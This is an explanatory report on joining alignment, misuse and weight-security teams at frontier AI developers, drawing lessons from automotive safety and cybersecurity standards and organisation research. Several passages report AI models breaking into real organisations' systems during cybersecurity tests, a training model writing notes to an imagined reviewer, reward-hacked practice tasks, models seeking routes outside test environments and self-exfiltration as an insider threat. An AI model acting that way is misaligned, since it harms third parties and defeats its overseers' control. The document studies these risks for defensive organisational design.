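# Organizational models for joining safety and security functions at frontier AI developers

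## Which teams are to be joined, and in what ways?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and divide the work of preventing harm among specialist teams. An alignment team studies and corrects a model's own behavioral tendencies. A misuse team, which some companies call safeguards or trust and safety, stops users from getting harmful help from a model. A weight-security team protects the weights, the files of numbers that hold a trained model, from theft and tampering. At some companies these teams report to different managers, even though each needs information that only the others have. A company can join them by putting them under one manager, having them review certain decisions together, or appointing someone to coordinate between them.

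### Harm that someone intends

Engineers in older industries distinguish safety, which protects against unintended harm such as a malfunction, from security, which protects against intended harm such as theft, sabotage or abuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply this distinction to AI and illustrate it with a message sent over a noisy line. To detect errors caused by noise, the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to see whether anything has changed. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. To guard against tampering, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

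Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a measure can reduce accidental harm from AI and still leave clear gaps against an attacker. Menon and Vidalis, who write about safety-critical systems, observe that safety and security specialists use different techniques to assess threats and different criteria for accepting risk. A safety engineer can often ask how frequently a part fails, but that question makes little sense when applied to an attacker, who looks for the one case the designers overlooked.

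Job titles and department names don't reliably show who does safety work and who does security work. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions of "safety" and "security" in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that "security" in AI sometimes means protecting systems from cyberattack and sometimes means the consequences of AI for national security. If security is distinguished from safety by whether harm is intended, a department called "trust and safety" does mostly security work.

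A model that acts against its operators is hard to classify. No person intends the harm, so the definition puts it under safety, where Lin and colleagues also place misaligned objectives, but the defences resemble security work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, sorts risks partly by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. ("Knowingly" is broad here and covers biases that a model picked up in training and does not try to hide.) Ordinary mistakes have no adversary, and standard engineering practice such as testing does much to prevent them. For misalignment, the paper proposes to train the model well and, in case the training fails, to treat it as an untrusted insider, with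 the access controls and monitoring that computer security uses for people.

The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary means for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act, makes a similar distinction. Its list of insider threats, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, includes a model that copies itself out of the company, alongside employees who need background checks. A further difficulty, according to Gekker and colleagues, is that AI agents have broad access, as employees do, but can act at the scale of an outside attack. Calling misalignment a safety problem is a workable convention because it makes the safety team responsible for finding the cause, but it doesn't settle who should build the containment.

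In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into real organizations' systems, and Anthropic had trouble deciding whether to classify the incidents as operational or alignment failures. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure. In August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both operational security and two alignment problems. By September, Anthropic had reversed its July assessment and called the models' behaviour misaligned.

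### What the three teams do all day

Much alignment work concerns training. Developers have a model practise on large numbers of automatically graded tasks, and a badly built task can reward cheating, which the model may then carry over to other work. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 its staff noticed a model in training writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and rolled back three days of training. In April the company froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for repair. Alignment researchers also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, rerun that reasoning from a chosen point with altered evidence, and inspect the model's internal activity.

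A misuse team starts by considering what a malicious user might want. In the sequence Shah and colleagues describe, staff first test whether the model can do something dangerous. If it can, they train it to refuse such requests, run classifiers that score its inputs and outputs for signs of harm, and restrict some uses to vetted customers. A red team, which attacks the system to find its weaknesses, then tries to get past these safeguards. The classifiers and the monitoring around them are the "filters" that most users encounter without noticing.

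Weight security is closer to conventional information security. Under the Code of Practice, developers are expected to keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, raise an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and limit how many people can access them directly. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these measures work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is equally consistent with good defences and with thefts that nobody has detected or disclosed.

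### Where one team's work depends on another's

A hand-off is a point where one team's work depends on what another team knows or decides. Each pair of the three teams has at least two hand-offs.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, roughly because a model that does what people ask is also more useful to people who ask for harm. Their argument concerns future, more general systems, and they think alignment methods that don't raise this risk are possible in principle. Still, it gives a misuse team reason to want to know when alignment training has changed how a model follows instructions. The alignment team also needs information from the misuse team. When Anthropic tested its safeguards against the 2026 incidents, it found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released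 models would have blocked the three main ones. Filters built to stop malicious users can evidently stop a misbehaving model as well, so a misuse team that switches them off for a test may remove protection the alignment team was counting on.

The clearest dependence between the misuse and weight-security teams concerns theft. The misuse filters run on the developer's servers, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. The thief can also remove safeguards trained into the model, a danger the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for the most capable systems. When the misuse team estimates the risk of a release, it therefore assumes that the weights will not be stolen. The weight-security team also needs the misuse team's test results. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as Shah and colleagues explain it, evidence of a dangerous capability triggers stronger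 security as well as restrictions on use. If the results arrive late, the company will have guarded the model at the wrong level in the meantime.

The alignment and weight security teams share an interest in the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps a model away from other systems. How strong the sandbox must be depends on how the model tends to behave, which the alignment team studies. The alignment team also relies on security staff to keep the training data clean. Gekker and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could plant material in that data to produce a model that works against its developer. The Code of Practice includes checks for such tampering among its security measures. Researchers who find a strange tendency in a model need to know whether it arose by accident or someone put it there.

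### Three ways to join them

A merged team does both safety and security work under one manager. When its members disagree about lifting a filter, that manager decides.

In a shared review, the teams stay separate and keep their own managers, but they examine the same decision at a set point before it takes effect. A meeting held after a model is released does not count as a shared review, because by then the teams can only share information and nobody can act on an objection.

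In an interface role, a named person carries information and settles conflicts between separate teams. Unlike a review, this work continues every day, even when nobody has recognised that there is a decision to make. How much the person can settle depends on how much authority the job carries.

A company can combine these models and choose differently for each pair of teams. For example, it might merge its misuse and weight security teams, keep alignment separate, require all of them to review each release, and appoint one person to prepare the review and follow up on unresolved issues. No study compares the three models directly at AI developers, so the evidence has to come from AI companies' disclosures about their own arrangements and from neighbouring fields, including car manufacturing, where companies staff safety and cybersecurity as separate jobs.

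Merging safety with security is different from merging either one with the researchers who build the models. The second kind of merger puts at risk the reviewers' independence, meaning their freedom from the management, budget and release goals of the people they review. An alignment team can share a manager with a weight-security team and still be separate from everyone who has a launch date to meet, but it loses that separation if it joins the group that trains the model. In return, it gains influence over training, where many of the problems it works on begin. Anthropic reports that its alignment-training and reinforcement-learning teams work together on improving practice tasks.

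A merged team can lose some independence even if it excludes the people who build the models. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the red team from the people who develop the defences it attacks, because the two may otherwise share blind spots. The recommendation comes from a research plan and is not based on a measured comparison, but it applies to any merged team that both builds filters and certifies them.

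### An invented case: four weeks without filters

In this invented case, a developer has trained a new model and intends to release it. Before the release, an outside evaluator will have access to the model without its usual filters for four weeks. The evaluator will use the model over a network connection, so the weights will stay on the developer's machines, and will run the tests in its own environments. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, as were the models in Anthropic's July incidents, which ran without classifiers but were not "helpful-only" versions, which lack this training.

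METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four weeks in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. The Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. It also provides for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards where suitable, since tests run with safeguards on may measure the safeguards rather than the model, but it asks developers to account for the added risk to model security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that a company might invite outside evaluators because some safety information is too sensitive to publish. The evaluators examine it and report their conclusions.

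The alignment team wants the evaluator to set long, realistic tasks and to read the model's reasoning, because outsiders may find tendencies that the staff have missed. This hope is reasonable, since Anthropic acknowledged that its own pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. But the team also fears that the model could do real damage during a test, with no filter to interrupt it. A badly built test makes this more likely. If a task has no permitted solution, a model may look for one outside the exercise, so Anthropic now asks its evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable.

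The misuse team wants an accurate measure of how much the model could help an attacker, because the release filters depend on it. The team also fears that someone other than the evaluator will get unfiltered access, perhaps with a stolen password. It would normally monitor traffic for signs of this, but it may not be able to do so during an external evaluation. Developers that sign the Code of Practice commit not to store or analyse exchanges between an external evaluator and the model without the evaluator's express permission.

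The weight-security team wants as few accounts as possible, passwords that expire when the four weeks end, and an evaluator with sound information security. It fears that someone could use the new connection to reach the systems that hold the weights, and that the model will break out of a weak test environment. It would like to inspect the evaluator's set-up first, but the release date is fixed, so each day of inspection would shorten the evaluator's four weeks by a day.

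Nobody has checked whether the evaluator's environment is closed to the internet. The alignment team assumes this is a security matter, the weight-security team has focused on the weights, which are not leaving the company, and the misuse team regards the evaluator as a trusted partner. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner had left such an environment open to the internet, and neither noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records.

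## How do car makers staff functional safety and cybersecurity?

Car makers usually treat functional safety and cybersecurity as two jobs. Functional safety deals with hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction, as when a faulty sensor makes the car brake on an empty road. Cybersecurity deals with attacks on those systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, in 2011. In 2021, ISO and SAE International, an association of engineers, jointly published ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard.

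In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher write that safety and security have often had their own regulation, standards, culture and engineering. They think this separation no longer works, because an attack can have hazardous consequences. According to Packt's *Interactions Between Functional Safety and Cybersecurity*, most electronic control units in a typical vehicle (the small computers that run functions such as steering and braking) are relevant to safety. An attacker who takes over one of them may be able to hurt someone.

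### A manager and a plan for each discipline

Under ISO 26262, a company that develops a safety-related system appoints a project manager, who must make sure that the safety work is done and that enough qualified people are available for it. The project manager also makes sure that a safety manager is appointed to plan and coordinate the work. One person may hold both posts. The safety manager is in charge of the safety plan, which lists each activity and who is responsible for it, and tracks progress against the plan. ISO 26262-2 (ISO, 2018), the standard's volume on management, treats planning, coordinating and tracking as the key management tasks, which continue after development through production, servicing and scrapping. Before production starts, the company assembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to release.

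ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) is less specific about posts. A company must assign responsibility for cybersecurity, give those responsible matching authority, and tell the rest of the organization who they are. On each project, someone must keep a cybersecurity plan and track the work against it. For each activity, the plan states the purpose, the staff and resources needed, the expected duration, the dependencies and the documents to be produced. It can be part of the general project plan if the cybersecurity activities are clearly distinguishable. The project team finishes by producing a cybersecurity case, the counterpart of the safety case.

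The title "cybersecurity manager" does not appear in the clauses on organization and project management. The industry modelled it on the safety manager. A company could comply by dividing the cybersecurity responsibilities among several people, whereas ISO 26262 assigns the planning of functional safety to one named role. In practice, many companies want one contact person, so the two disciplines look more alike on an organization chart than in the standards.

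A project can also leave the cybersecurity process at the first planning step, which is to decide whether the part is relevant to cybersecurity. If the answer is no, planning stops. A safety engineer who knows how the part can affect the car could help with that decision, but the planning clause doesn't require anyone to consult one.

### What the two disciplines must tell each other

Both standards require communication between disciplines. One objective of clause 5 of ISO 26262-2 is a safety culture that "promotes effective communication with other disciplines related to functional safety". Under clause 5.4.2, the organization "shall create, foster, and sustain a safety culture" and must have working communication channels between functional safety, cybersecurity and other related disciplines. Annex E, "Guidance on potential interaction of functional safety with cybersecurity", gives more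 detailed advice, but it is informative, so ISO's rules for the standard don't allow it to be treated as a requirement.

Clause 5 of ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching requirement. The organization must identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and keep channels open to them, so that they can decide how cybersecurity fits into existing processes and can exchange relevant information. A note names information technology security, functional safety and privacy. The standard requires the channels but only suggests what specialists might exchange through them: threat scenarios and hazards, each side's goals, and cybersecurity requirements that conflict or compete with functional safety requirements. Another note suggests that training for cybersecurity staff cover the company's rules on functional safety.

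Neither standard specifies how often safety and cybersecurity staff should meet, who should attend or who decides when they disagree. Khatun, Wagner and colleagues complain in *Identification of Interface Related Factors Between Safety Management System and Cybersecurity Management* (2023) that the standards do not explain the interface between the two disciplines in detail for the concept and development phases. BSI, the British standards body, also finds little practical day-to-day guidance on combining functional safety and cybersecurity in general. It reports that specialists want ways to consider each other's discipline without changing how they already work.

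Wagner's *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry* offers some evidence of what happens under such a duty. It draws on interviews with cybersecurity professionals at six car makers. The study looked at cybersecurity across the engineering, production and back-end divisions, not at the boundary between safety and security, but the same standard requires communication channels there too. Four of the six companies had some kind of cross-divisional strategy, though they often applied it unevenly. Vehicle engineers spoke of "attack paths" where information technology staff spoke of "likelihood". Divisions rated risks on scales that were hard to compare, and they rarely shared their assumptions about one another. The sample is small, but evidently two divisions can have the channel that a written duty requires and still communicate little through it.

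Car makers work to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, but the wording may soon change because ISO is preparing a third edition. Work on the new management volume began in October 2024, according to the *Road vehicles* project entry from DIN, the German standards body. ISO listed Part 8, on supporting processes, as a second working draft in March 2026, and by October had moved it to the stage at which national standards bodies vote on a draft. ISO also has a working draft, *WD 26262-7.2*, of a replacement for the volume on production and operation. The testing company UL Solutions predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the finished edition would not appear before 2027, and the drafts are consistent with that.

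### How far a reviewer must stand from the work

ISO 26262 also sets four grades of independence for the people who carry out confirmation measures, which are the reviews, audits and assessments used to judge whether a project has achieved functional safety.

| Grade | Is the check compulsory? | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Recommended only | Someone other than the author of the work |
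| I1 | Yes | Someone other than the author of the work |
| I2 | Yes | Someone outside the author's team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Yes | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The grade depends mainly on how dangerous a failure would be. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together the three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The final functional safety assessment needs grade I3 for an ASIL D system and at least grade I2 for an ASIL C system.

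The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 whatever the level, because a team that rated its own hazards too low would also reduce the scrutiny of all later work. A company should therefore not leave the rating to people with a deadline.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires the person who plans and performs a cybersecurity assessment to be independent, but it sets no compulsory grades of independence. A note allows companies to use the scheme from ISO 26262. The assessor could be someone from another team or department, such as quality assurance, or from an outside organization. The assessor must have access to the relevant information and tools and the cooperation of the staff doing the work. A company may also decide, based on risk, not to hold an assessment, provided that someone independent reviews the reasons. The same part of a car can therefore have a safety assessor from outside the department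 and a cybersecurity assessor from another team within it.

Two specialists who report to the same direct superior cannot review each other's work at grade I2, even if their training differs. A company that puts its safety and cybersecurity staff under one manager therefore has to find more of its reviewers outside that manager's team.

### Two managers on one project

Eclipse S-CORE is an open-source project in which companies develop common base software for the computers in cars. Unlike most companies, it publishes its job descriptions and rules for safety and security staff. It is not a car maker, but it has to organize safety and cybersecurity work according to the same two standards as car makers. The vehicle project that uses the software remains responsible for the finished system's compliance (Eclipse S-CORE, 2026).

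The Eclipse S-CORE project has a safety manager and a security manager. According to its *Roles*, the safety manager writes the safety plan, reports on progress, approves the safety analyses, coaches the rest of the project and checks that everyone on the safety team has the necessary skills. The project elects its safety manager in public, and candidates need a master's degree or comparable experience, three years of managing safety topics, and a record of contributions to the project.

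In Eclipse S-CORE's *Roles*, the security manager's description is nearly the same as the safety manager's, with ISO/SAE 21434 in place of ISO 26262 and the same requirements for a degree and three years of experience. The security manager also keeps a list of all the software's components, so that the project can tell when somebody finds a weakness in one of them. The main difference is that the project marks the safety role as valid but the security role as a draft, with the security audit still "to be discussed". Khatun and colleagues noticed that security management is also less mature than safety management in the industry at large.

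In a 2025 version of Eclipse S-CORE's role list, the safety manager and the security manager can each refuse to approve a work product, which stops it from moving on, and can start the publication of a safety anomaly or a security vulnerability. They can recommend the software's release but cannot release it themselves. Neither description includes a duty to talk to the other manager. Each manager is expected to know one standard, and training in both subjects is preferred only for the project leads above them.

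Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Safety Plan* allows the safety manager to escalate a conflict with the project manager to the project leads, who make the final decision and can replace the holder of any role. But the plan also makes the project leads the project manager for the purposes of ISO 26262. A safety manager who objected to the project manager's decision would then be appealing to whoever made it, and could be replaced by them. This may only be loose wording, since the plan is a draft and equates the project manager with the technical lead in another passage. External specialists also carry out the safety audit and decide alone whether the project passes. Even so, a company that copies the two-manager pattern has to make sure that appeals go to someone other than the person who made the disputed decision.

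The plan calls for safety meetings at least every two months, with extra meetings when a question needs clearing up. That may be often enough for base software that the project expects to be ready for cars entering production in 2030, but it would be very slow for a team whose product changes weekly.

### One person in both posts

Under both standards, a company can appoint one engineer as both safety manager and cybersecurity manager. The S-CORE descriptions suggest that someone qualified for one post would need only a second round of training and some years of practice to qualify for the other. Combining the posts makes the most sense at a small supplier or on a part with few hazards, where neither job would be full-time. Nobody appears to have published how many companies do this.

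The technical argument for giving both roles to one person is that safety and cybersecurity analysis are similar. Piatek (2025), in a thesis that draws on more than ten years of industry experience, notes that both disciplines identify risks, analyse weaknesses and choose countermeasures, and recommends analysing the two together with common tools. But two managers can do this joint analysis without combining their roles.

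Combining the safety and security posts hides disagreements between the two functions. When a safety requirement conflicts with a security requirement, two managers have to write to each other, and an assessor can later read what they wrote, whereas a single manager can resolve the conflict without writing anything down. Larger merged teams have other advantages and drawbacks, but on a vehicle project the missing record is the most immediate drawback. A company can reduce the problem by having the manager log every such conflict for the independent assessor.

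### Central departments and Regulation 155

Independent reviewers, trainers and specialists in rare topics need somewhere to work when a vehicle project ends, so large car makers have an incentive to keep a central group that lends people to projects. Grade I3 strengthens this incentive because it requires a reviewer to be independent of a department's management and resources, which means the reviewer must come from another part of the company or from another company.

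Moritz Schneider's career at BMW illustrates the work that lies outside any single project. Schneider is a functional safety expert who since late 2025 has also led the international working group responsible for ISO 26262. According to his interview with Hengl, *Safety as a commitment to people*, his past duties include safety management and safety engineering, training, audits and assessments, and setting up the BMW Group's safety management system, which is a company-wide task. The interview does not describe BMW's organization chart, so it illustrates only the tasks.

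Regulation adds a stronger reason for a central function, at least in cybersecurity. UN Regulation 155 applies in the European Union, Japan and a number of other markets. Before an authority there approves a new type of vehicle under the regulation, the manufacturer must hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, that its cybersecurity management system meets the rules. Khatun and colleagues quote the definition of such a system, which covers "organizational processes, responsibilities, and governance" for dealing with cyber threats to vehicles. Because the certificate concerns the company as well as the car, somebody at headquarters has to be able to tell the authority who is responsible for what, across all projects and for years after the engineers on one project have moved to the next.

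The definition specifies no job titles or headcount, so Regulation 155 shapes staffing indirectly. Even so, most of the companies in Wagner's interviews had built their cybersecurity work around it. The legal basis for safety management is patchier. Schneider mentions safety management systems under Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, as well as a separate management system for software updates under Regulation 156. A car maker with an assisted-driving function may therefore need to show officials a cybersecurity system, an update system and a safety system, each with its own documents. It can run all three from one department, but the separate paperwork gives it little reason to.

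To connect such systems, Khatun and colleagues propose two service offices, one for safety and one for cybersecurity. Each would collect information relevant to the other side, send it to the other office, and distribute what it receives to the people responsible. They take the idea of a safety office from civil aviation. They also suggest that the two departments sign the kind of written agreement car makers already use with suppliers, which sets out who does each task and who delivers each document. To find out which management factors matter most, they surveyed 11 people, including four industry specialists in functional safety and three in cybersecurity. The survey is too small to show that the offices would work, so the proposal is better read as a design.

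Wagner arrives at a similar arrangement from the interviews, with a steering committee to resolve conflicts and liaisons who understand more than one division and can translate between them. The experts also insisted on support from top management, because efforts to integrate tend to stall without it. Even if a central department provides the liaisons, it can't give them the authority to make two divisions listen.

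### A steering unit that has to check its messages

The steps in this example follow the two standards, but the company, the design and all the timings are invented.

A car maker buys an electric steering unit from a supplier. The unit helps the driver turn the wheels with a motor, and it can also steer on request from a separate lane-keeping computer. Each company has a safety manager and a cybersecurity manager, so four people share the planning. The companies divide the tasks in two written agreements, one for safety and one for cybersecurity.

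The safety engineers begin with the hazard analysis. They consider what would happen if the motor turned the wheels at motorway speed without a request. The swerve could be fatal, cars spend a lot of time on motorways, and hardly any driver could correct it in time. Each of these three factors gets the highest rating, which makes this an ASIL D hazard. The engineers set a safety goal that the unit must never steer without a valid request, and derive more detailed requirements from it. One requires the lane-keeping computer to send a stop message if it detects that it is malfunctioning, and the motor to stop following that computer's requests within 20 milliseconds of the fault.

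Meanwhile, the cybersecurity engineers carry out a threat analysis of the same unit. They identify the steering request as something to protect, since it must reach the motor unaltered. Then they describe the harm (the same swerve), how an attacker could cause it (by forging a request), and the route the attacker could take (through the car's mobile data connection and onto its internal network). They rate the attack's impact and feasibility, and derive the risk from those ratings.

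ISO/SAE 21434 uses the severity classes of ISO 26262 for injuries, so cybersecurity engineers can reuse the severity ratings that safety engineers have already justified. They cannot reuse the ratings for how often a driving situation occurs, because an attacker, unlike a random fault, can wait until the car is on a motorway.

To block forged requests, the cybersecurity manager wants every message from the lane-keeping computer to carry a code calculated with a secret key. The safety engineers already protect the messages with a checksum, but a checksum only catches accidental errors. The steering unit will take 3 milliseconds to verify the code before it acts on a message.

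The safety manager has already allotted 18 of the permitted 20 milliseconds: 8 to detect the fault, 5 to send the stop message, and 5 for the motor to let go. The security check would protect the car against forged messages, but it would add 3 milliseconds, putting the total 1 millisecond over the safety limit.

Each plan looks complete on its own, so the conflict is visible only if someone compares them. The example in clause 5 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers this kind of exchange. If the channel is a formality, the test engineers will probably find the conflict when they put the parts together, and by then the supplier may have ordered the chips.

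Suppose the two managers at the car maker do compare their requirements, and call in their counterparts at the supplier. Leaving out the check would meet the timing requirement but let an attacker steer the car, so the cybersecurity manager refuses. A faster chip would cut the check to 1 millisecond and the total to 19, but would raise the price of every car. The supplier's engineers suggest that the unit obey a stop message at once and verify it afterwards, but still verify every steering request before acting on it.

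That last design is attractive because forging a stop message is less dangerous than forging the other message. A forged stop message can switch off lane keeping, but the driver can still steer. The design does add work, because the cybersecurity engineers must analyse forged stop messages as a separate threat and the safety engineers must consider what happens if assistance disappears suddenly in the middle of a bend.

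Neither standard specifies who makes this choice. The sensible division is for each manager to decide which designs are acceptable in their own discipline, and for the project manager to choose among the designs both accept, since the remaining differences are in cost and schedule. If no design satisfies both managers, the decision should go to someone above the project manager with authority over both disciplines, for the reason the S-CORE rules illustrate. In this case, both managers accept either the faster chip or the special treatment of stop messages, so the project manager chooses the special treatment because it is cheaper. Both managers then update their plans.

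Several people then have to agree before the unit goes into production. Because the hazard is ASIL D, an assessor of grade I3 has to find the safety case convincing. If the company has chosen to hold a cybersecurity assessment, an independent assessor recommends acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection. ISO/SAE 21434 allows release only if the argument in the cybersecurity case is convincing, any assessment confirms it, and the company has accepted the requirements that apply after development. ISO 26262 requires the name and signature of the person responsible for the release. That person is typically someone responsible for the product, not either of the two managers who supply the arguments.

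### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer could adopt some of this within weeks by naming one owner for each of its alignment, misuse and weight-security plans and requiring the owners to exchange any conflicting requirements. Such conflicts already exist, for example over how long outsiders should have access to a model. Wagner's interviews suggest that a general instruction to communicate will not be enough. The steering example works because the managers compare two specific lists that include numbers before anyone buys the parts.

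The independence grades apply to AI developers almost unchanged because they depend on reporting lines and nothing in them is specific to cars. A developer could require grade I3 for its riskiest releases, and anyone could check compliance against an organization chart. For example, an alignment researcher whose department head also sets the launch date would not qualify under I3.

Other parts of the car makers' approach depend on conditions that AI developers do not have. Engineers know a steering unit's short list of functions before they build it, and when they reuse or modify a component, they analyse what has changed. The developer of a large AI model learns much of what the model can do by testing it after training, and may keep training it during the tests. A hazard analysis written at the start would be out of date by the time anyone reviewed it. The plans would therefore need revision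 far more often than on a vehicle project, and a meeting every two months would miss most of the important changes.

AI developers are also not subject to type approval. A car maker that neglects its cybersecurity management could lose the certificate it needs to sell new models, which gives its cybersecurity manager strong leverage with project managers. Schneider mentions that an equivalent management system for AI is under discussion as a way to assess compliance with the EU's AI Act. For now, safety staff at AI developers must rely much more on the authority their executives give them.

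Perhaps the hardest thing for AI developers to reproduce is the common scale. The safety and cybersecurity engineers in the example could argue about a millisecond because both rated the swerve by the injuries it would cause. An alignment team and a weight-security team have no comparable scale for judging whether a stolen model is worse than one that sabotages its own tests. The car makers' split is also simpler, because safety engineers handle malfunctions and cybersecurity engineers handle attackers. A model that looks for a way around its restrictions is a malfunction that behaves like an attacker, and neither kind of manager at a car maker has had to plan for a component that does this.

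One less conspicuous rule transfers well to AI developers. Suppliers often develop a part before they know which car it will go into, so they have to make assumptions about its surroundings. ISO/SAE 21434 requires them to write those assumptions down, and whoever later builds the part into a system must check that they hold. A developer sending an AI model to an outside evaluator is in much the same position. In the invented case of the four-week test, all three teams assumed that the evaluator's environment was closed to the internet. Under the suppliers' rule, the developer would have listed that assumption and named the person who had to confirm it before the filters came off.

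## What decides how closely two teams need to work?

The two managers in the steering example had to work closely because each one's design used time the other had planned to use. Most pairs of teams in a company need much less contact. Organization researchers have tried to explain the difference since the 1960s, first by studying manufacturers and later by analysing the records of software projects.

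### Three kinds of dependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), James Thompson, a sociologist at Indiana University, proposed that how closely two units need to work together depends on how work passes between them. Under pooled dependence, no work passes between them, and each contributes separately to the whole. A textbook from RVCC, an American community college, gives a chain of restaurants as an example. Under sequential dependence, work passes one way, as on an assembly line. Under reciprocal dependence, work goes back and forth. For example, an airline's mechanics supply aircraft that are fit to fly, and its crews bring back aircraft that need repair.

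Each kind of dependence needs its own form of coordination. Units with pooled dependence can follow common rules and otherwise ignore each other. Units in a sequence also need a schedule, so that the second is ready when the first finishes. Units with reciprocal dependence each learn things during the work that change what the other should do, so they have to keep adjusting to each other. Thompson called this mutual adjustment, and it takes the most effort because people have to keep talking. Rules work without any conversation, and a schedule needs one only when somebody makes or breaks it.

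*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the predictions about grouping that follow from these costs. A company first puts reciprocally dependent jobs together, in one local group with some freedom to run itself. Next it groups jobs that form a sequence, and last it groups similar jobs so that they can share rules. Some dependence will still cross group boundaries. Thompson expected companies to handle it with task forces or project groups when it is reciprocal, and with committees when it is sequential. Where common rules apply to several groups, he expected liaison positions to connect those groups with whoever writes the rules.

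The three ways of joining safety and security teams fit Thompson's scheme fairly well. A merged team is his common group, a shared review is a kind of committee, and an interface role is a liaison position, or something stronger if it carries authority. By his reasoning, a developer has a good case for merging two teams only if each keeps changing the other's work.

Thompson offered these ideas as propositions about organizations that act rationally, not as measured results. They also address only the effort of coordination, not the independence of reviewers. A red team and the people who build filters are highly reciprocally dependent, since the red team attacks, the builders repair, and the red team attacks again. Thompson's rule implies putting them together, which Shah and colleagues advise against.

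### Galbraith's ladder of links

In 1973, Jay Galbraith, who wrote about organization design, listed seven ways to link departments, from the simplest to the most elaborate: direct contact between managers, a liaison, a temporary task force, a lasting team, an integrating role, a stronger managerial linking role, and a matrix. A company has reason to go no further down the list than it needs to, because the later links take up more staff time or move more power out of the departments.

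Direct contact means two managers talk without going through their superiors. A liaison role makes one person responsible for such contact but carries no formal authority. In the early 1960s, for example, some purchasing departments stationed their own engineers in the engineering department. These engineers helped write specifications, so they could raise purchasing's concerns before anyone had settled on a design.

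A task force brings people from several departments together to solve one problem and then disbands. Galbraith described an aerospace company that held weekly design reviews. When a significant problem came up, the company appointed a group, gave it a deadline and limited what it could decide. A standing team does similar work on recurring problems. Boeing had production planning committees for sections of its aircraft. For the wing, for example, people from engineering, manufacturing and quality control met regularly.

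An integrating manager has authority over decisions that cross departments, but not over the people in them. Galbraith distinguished three degrees of this authority. At the lowest, the manager approves decisions the departments have already made. At the next, the manager gets involved earlier, for instance by drafting a budget that the departments must approve. At the highest, the manager sets the budget and pays the departments for their work. A managerial linking role is an integrating role with more formal power. In a matrix, some employees answer to two managers.

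How the company judges its integrator also matters. In 1976, Leonard Sayles gave the example of a product manager about to launch a new soap. The head of market research wanted to run the standard field test in two cities. The product manager objected because the test would delay the launch past 1 September and could lose the company a large customer. A good integrator would weigh both concerns, but companies judge product managers by how well their products sell. An AI developer would create the same problem if it asked the person responsible for a launch date to settle disputes between its safety teams.

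### Counting the links

Direct contact between two teams takes little effort, but the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of teams. Each of n teams can pair with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three teams make 3 pairs, six make 15, and ten make 45.

A coordinator who deals with every team needs only one link to each. For ten teams, that means 10 links instead of the 45 needed if every team deals directly with every other. A developer with three teams has 3 links either way, so it would need another reason for a coordinator, such as that nobody has time to maintain the links or notices when one fails. The number of direct links rises quickly if the developer divides its misuse team into separate groups for biology, cyberattacks and fraud, and each group deals with the other teams directly.

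Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* applies the same formula to individual engineers. If three teams have ten members each, the 30 people form 435 possible pairs, and 300 of those pairs cross a team boundary. Merging the teams changes who settles disagreements, but it doesn't reduce the number of pairs or the number of people who may need to know something. If each pair of teams instead communicates through one contact on each side, three links can replace the 300, provided that the contacts recognise what is worth passing on.

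### Departments that differ and still cooperate

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's article "Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations" (1967) compared the sales, production and research departments of six industrial companies and examined how they cooperated. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, the data came from questionnaires and interviews with senior executives. Differentiation is the degree to which departments differ in outlook, including their goals, how far ahead they look and how they deal with people. Integration is how well they work together despite those differences.

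In the companies with the best economic results, departments differed enough to suit their separate tasks and still cooperated, even though people who think alike find it easier to agree.

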